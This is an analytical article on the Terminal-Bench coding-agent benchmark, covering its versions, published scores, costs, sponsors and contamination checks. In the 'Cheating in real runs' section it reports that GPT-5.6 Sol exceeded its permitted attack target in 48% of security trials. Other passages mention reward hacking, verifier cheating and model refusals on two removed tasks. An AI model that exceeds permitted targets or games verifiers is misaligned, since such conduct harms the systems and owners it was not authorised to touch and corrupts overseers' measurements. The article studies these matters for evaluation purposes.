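Individual tasks have version numbers too, and the benchmark's number follows the largest change in any of them. If the team rewrites the instructions for three tasks, agents have to repeat only those three. Version 4.0 changed the limits for every task, so every agent had to repeat them all. The costs that Snorkel AI lists for 22 of the agents on the version 4.0 leaderboard add up to about $80,000.

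Version 4.1 is the kind of update that takes less work. It keeps the same 66 tasks, with corrected verifiers and better protection against reward hacking, and the team added a separate set of 63 tasks that need no graphics processor. On November 9, 2026, Snorkel AI announced that version 4.1 was available, and the official Terminal-Bench instructions still listed 4.1.0 as the current version on November 24. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 65.8% on version 4.1, one point higher than on version 4.0, a difference of about three trials.

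Results can change much more when the first number of the version changes. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored almost the same on version 3.0, at 33.8% and 34.4%. On version 4.0, Fable 5 scored 44.5% and Sol 37.3%. The removal of eight tasks can explain only part of Fable 5's rise. Fable 5 had passed the equivalent of 25 of the 74 tasks in version 3.0. Even if it had failed all eight removed tasks, removing them would have raised its score only to 25 out of 66, or 37.9%. Repairs, longer time limits, different settings or luck must account for the rest.

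Marten acknowledges that users want to compare models without following many versions. He also suspects that benchmark creators avoid repairs because they want AI companies to adopt their work and don't like to point out its flaws. The usual alternative is to leave the faults in place until people abandon the benchmark. OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked selection of SWE-bench problems, after finding that faulty design and contamination had made its scores meaningless. It told developers to use another test instead, but switching tests breaks comparisons with older results more completely than releasing a new version does.

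Repairing tasks continuously is the better choice if people keep track of the versions. The Terminal-Bench team asks companies to cite the exact version number and compare scores only within that version's leaderboard. The team can rerun or regrade the agents on its own leaderboard, but the scores in companies' old announcements don't change.

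## What the scores show and how AI companies use them

AI companies cite Terminal-Bench scores mainly when they announce new models. Anthropic's Claude 4 set a new best score on its release in May 2025, according to Terminal-Bench. A month later Warp, which makes terminal software, introduced its own agent, which completed 52% of the tasks and took first place on the leaderboard.

In December 2025, OpenAI announced GPT-5.2-Codex with a score of 64% on version 2.0, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex advances software engineering with better reasoning and context understanding* (2025). *Terminal-Bench Hard*, a page in the directory There's AI For That, lists scores that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese company Moonshot published for their own models between February and April 2026. They range from 66.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 to 82.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The directory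 labels them all "Terminal-Bench Hard", which is the name of a different set of tasks, and ranks them alongside a score from September 2025, before version 2.0 existed. The ranking therefore mixes results from different tests.

OpenAI gave the benchmark its most prominent place yet in September 2026, when it opened its *GPT-6 Astra* page with five charts, two of which show Terminal-Bench 4.0 and its scientific offshoot, Terminal-Bench-Science. Astra leads on all five tests, but not on some further down the page, such as Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions on which three Claude models beat it by at least six points. The opening charts are therefore partly a selection of flattering results. OpenAI also reports each model's highest score across effort settings, which control how much a model reasons before it acts.

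Astra's lead on Terminal-Bench 4.0 was small. OpenAI reports 57.9% for Astra and 55.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, a difference of about seven trials out of 330. The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) measured Astra at 56% in its own run, so the gap between the two Astra scores is almost as large as Astra's lead over Claude. Both sources show a much larger improvement over OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 37% in each. This is some evidence that OpenAI's figure was roughly right.

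Other tests can now take Terminal-Bench's place in announcements. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, and *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) used FrontierCode 2.0 and FrontierSWE v2 to show the model's lead in coding.

### Scores by version

The table gives some of the highest scores published for each version. Those for June 2025, July 2026 and October 2026 come from the official leaderboard, and the rest come from OpenAI's announcements.

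| Date | Version | Model or agent | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 1.0 | Warp | 52% |
| December 2025 | 2.0 | GPT-5.2-Codex | 64% |
| April 2026 | 2.0 | GPT-5.5 | 82.7% |
| June 2026 | 2.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.8% |
| July 2026 | 3.0 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.4% |
| September 2026 | 4.0 | GPT-6 Astra | 57.9% |
| October 2026 | 4.0 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 64.8% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell by 54 points within weeks because the benchmark's tasks changed. Claude Fable 5's score fell by 50 points for the same reason, from 83.8% on version 2.1 to 33.8% on version 3.0, according to Terminal-Bench. (Its score is listed as 83.1% on the version 2.1 leaderboard.) A score of 34% on version 3.0 can therefore reflect the same ability as a score in the eighties on version 2.1.

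The new tasks made some differences between models easier to see. On version 2.1, the small model GPT-5.6 Luna scored 75.7% and seemed nearly as good as Fable 5. On version 3.0, Luna passed only 14.3% of its trials, less than half of Fable 5's share.

Scores then rose quickly again. Claude Opus 5 reached 43.5% on version 3.0 at its highest effort setting, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. On version 4.0, OpenAI lists Opus 5 at 52.6%, and by October its successor, Opus 5.5, had reached 64.8% on the official leaderboard. If scores keep rising at that pace, version 4.0 will soon stop distinguishing between the leading models.

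Artificial Analysis keeps a separate series of version 4.0 scores from its own runs. They shouldn't be ranked with the official scores, because the choice of agent program alone can change a score by several points. In November 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was first with 67.2%, followed by Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with 65.2% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra with 64.1%. Each still fails about a third of the time. Claude Fable 5.2, the leader of the company's broader Intelligence Index, isn't in the top three, either because it scored lower or because Artificial Analysis had not run it on this test.

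### What a score costs

Models with similar scores can cost very different amounts to run. On version 3.0, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 scored less than a point apart, but Sol cost about 40% less and used about half as many tokens, according to Terminal-Bench. Sol took many small actions, while Fable 5 wrote more and acted less often.

Price per token is a poor guide to the cost of a finished task. Artificial Analysis ran GPT-6 Astra on its Coding Agent Index, which combines Terminal-Bench 4.0 with two other tests. Astra used a third of Sol's tokens but cost $7.09 per task, about 15% more than Sol, because its tokens are more expensive. Astra and Fable 5.1 both scored 62 on the index, but Astra cost about 40% less per task, which implies that Fable 5.1 cost nearly $12 per task.

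Higher effort settings can also waste money. Franzen reports that on FrontierCode 2.0, Claude Fable 5.2 cost an average of $6.72 per task at its "high" setting. At "max" it cost $44.70 and scored lower than at the setting just below. The pattern may differ somewhat on Terminal-Bench, but a table like OpenAI's, which gives each model's best score at any setting, doesn't show how much the last few points cost.

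The largest claimed cost difference comes from OpenAI's comparison of its GPT-6.2 Astra with a rival's model, Fable 5.2. OpenAI says Astra did better on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at 5% of Fable's cost, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). Yet the two models have the same list prices, $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens.

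### Terminal-Bench-Science

In August 2026, the Terminal-Bench team and researchers in several sciences released a sister benchmark, Terminal-Bench-Science. Its 70 tasks come from scientists' own research in the life, physical, Earth, mathematical and engineering sciences. Its stated purpose is to encourage agents that can take over slow technical work and leave scientists more time to choose research questions. A second aim is for scientists, rather than AI companies or sellers of training data, to decide what counts as scientific ability.

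When the benchmark launched, the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 30.0%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 22.4%, Fable 5 scored 21.4%, and most of the others scored below 11%. Within weeks, OpenAI reported 52.6% for Fable 5.1 and 64.6% for GPT-6 Astra. In November it announced that GPT-6.2 Astra scored nine points higher than GPT-6 Astra for less than a third of the cost, which would put the newer model at about 74%. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) also found OpenAI in the lead on this benchmark.

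A benchmark that starts at 30% and passes 70% in about three months has either caught a very fast improvement or become easier to prepare for. Other results on OpenAI's page offer some evidence for both explanations. Between Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the score on Terminal-Bench-Science rose by 42 points. On three other science tests, the same change of model made much less difference:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
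|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 22.4% | 64.6% |
| GeneBench Pro | 32.3% | 37.1% |
| MedChemBench | 47.4% | 49.3% |
| LifeSciBench | 59.9% | 60.3% |

Astra may have become better at carrying out long technical jobs, a skill that matters more on Terminal-Bench-Science than on the other three. If it had become a much better scientist, its scores on those three would probably have risen more. OpenAI also tested both models on security flaws from the previous three months, because older flaws might have been in the training data. The success rate rose from 5.5% to 39.0%. OpenAI built and ran this test itself, but the result suggests that a model can improve this much without having seen the tasks.

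### Training for the test

The only safeguard against training on Terminal-Bench's public tasks is a marker string that AI companies can choose to use to filter them out. The team also collects and reviews new tasks in public. It called for contributions to version 3.0 in March 2026, four months before the release, so companies could probably read some of the tasks before anyone used them to rank models.

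The switch to version 3.0 gave a rough check on whether any one company had trained heavily on the old tasks. If one had, its models should have done worse on the new tasks relative to other companies' models. Terminal-Bench gives scores on both versions for six models, and their order hardly changed. Fable 5 came first both times. Grok 4.5 fell from second to fourth, but on the old tasks it had been less than a point ahead of the two models that overtook it. The check can't detect training on the old tasks if every company did it to the same extent.

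Training on similar tasks is harder to judge because it isn't cheating. Harbor exists partly to let developers do it, and a model that practices on thousands of terminal jobs may well get better at terminal work in general. But it may instead learn the narrower skill of finishing jobs that a script can check.

The gap between two models can vary widely from one coding test to another. In OpenAI's tables, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scores 73.8% on the coding test DeepSWE, almost the same as GPT-6 Astra's 74.1%. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Flash scores 19.1%, a third of Astra's score. Flash may be weak at long and varied jobs, or Google may have trained it less on tasks like those in Terminal-Bench, but the scores don't show which.

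### Cheating in real runs

Newer versions of the benchmark tell agents not to look up solutions online and rely on them to comply, so it matters how well agents respect limits when a task is hard.

OpenAI tested something close to this for the launch of Astra. It gave models difficult or impossible security tasks and recorded whether they went beyond the target they had permission to attack. OpenAI reports that, without the safeguards it uses in its products, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the target 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. Looking up an answer is a much smaller violation than attacking the wrong computer, and a company's test of its own models deserves some caution. Still, Sol's result makes it hard to assume that an agent will obey an instruction, and Astra's suggests that training can make obedience much more likely.

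Claude Opus 5.5 scored a point higher on version 4.1, which has corrected verifiers, than on version 4.0. If many of its passes on version 4.0 had come from cheating that the new verifiers catch, its score should have fallen, so a large amount of such cheating seems unlikely. Some of the corrections may have helped honest attempts that the old tests wrongly failed, which could hide a small loss from caught cheating.

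### Benchmark tasks and everyday work

The paper *TerminalWorld* argues that tasks written by hand for a benchmark differ from what people do in a terminal every day. This is partly deliberate, because the Terminal-Bench team looks for hard jobs that a script can check, which excludes plenty of ordinary work. An agent that scores 65% could therefore do more than 65% of someone's terminal work, because the team leaves out easy jobs, or less, because it leaves out jobs with no clear right answer.

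Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two models that lead its own index of AI capabilities. One organization's tasks can't represent all work, and Epoch's are not necessarily terminal tasks. The results are still a useful comparison with Terminal-Bench scores, because an employer needs the whole piece of work to be good enough to use, and a verifier only runs the tests that somebody thought to write.

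In November 2026, Chris Barber surveyed 56 people in AI, who ranked Terminal-Bench 4 first, though their most common comment was that they didn't trust benchmarks. The sample is too small to represent the whole field. A survey of opinions also measures a test's reputation, which may come partly from its regular appearance in announcements, and can't show that the scores predict useful work.

### Money from the companies on the leaderboard

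OpenAI, Anthropic, Z.ai and SpaceX AI, whose models the benchmark ranks, gave grants for the version 4.0 leaderboard runs, as did the Laude Institute. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had sponsored version 3.0, along with companies such as Scale AI and Turing, which sell training data. Two people who worked on the benchmark also have ties to Anthropic. Gian Segato ran the experiments that the team used to set version 4.0's limits, and he devised the method behind Anthropic's study of computing resources. Ludwig Schmidt, an early advisor, now works at Anthropic.

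Such ties could matter in small decisions. For version 4.0, the team removed two tasks because models refused to do them. Removing them makes sense if the aim is to measure ability, but it most helps the models that refuse most often. When Anthropic tested Fable 5 on version 2.1, safety refusals occurred in about a fifth of the trials. Removing two tasks can change a score by at most about three points, but the leading models are often closer together than that.

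The team responds to concerns about favoritism by working in public. According to its Terminal-Bench 4.0 announcement, the data behind the version 4.0 results are on Harbor's website, and anyone can see which complaints about tasks the team accepted or rejected and how it made the repairs. A rival who suspects favoritism can therefore check the records and rerun the tasks. The funders also compete with each other, so a change that favored one would give the others a reason to object. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which leads Artificial Analysis's list, comes from a company that isn't a named sponsor of either version.

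Openness is less effective against a bias that all the funders share. They all benefit from a test on which scores rise quickly and new models look much better than old ones. A company with no model to sell might have paid for a different test, such as one that also counts the damage an agent does while reaching a correct result.
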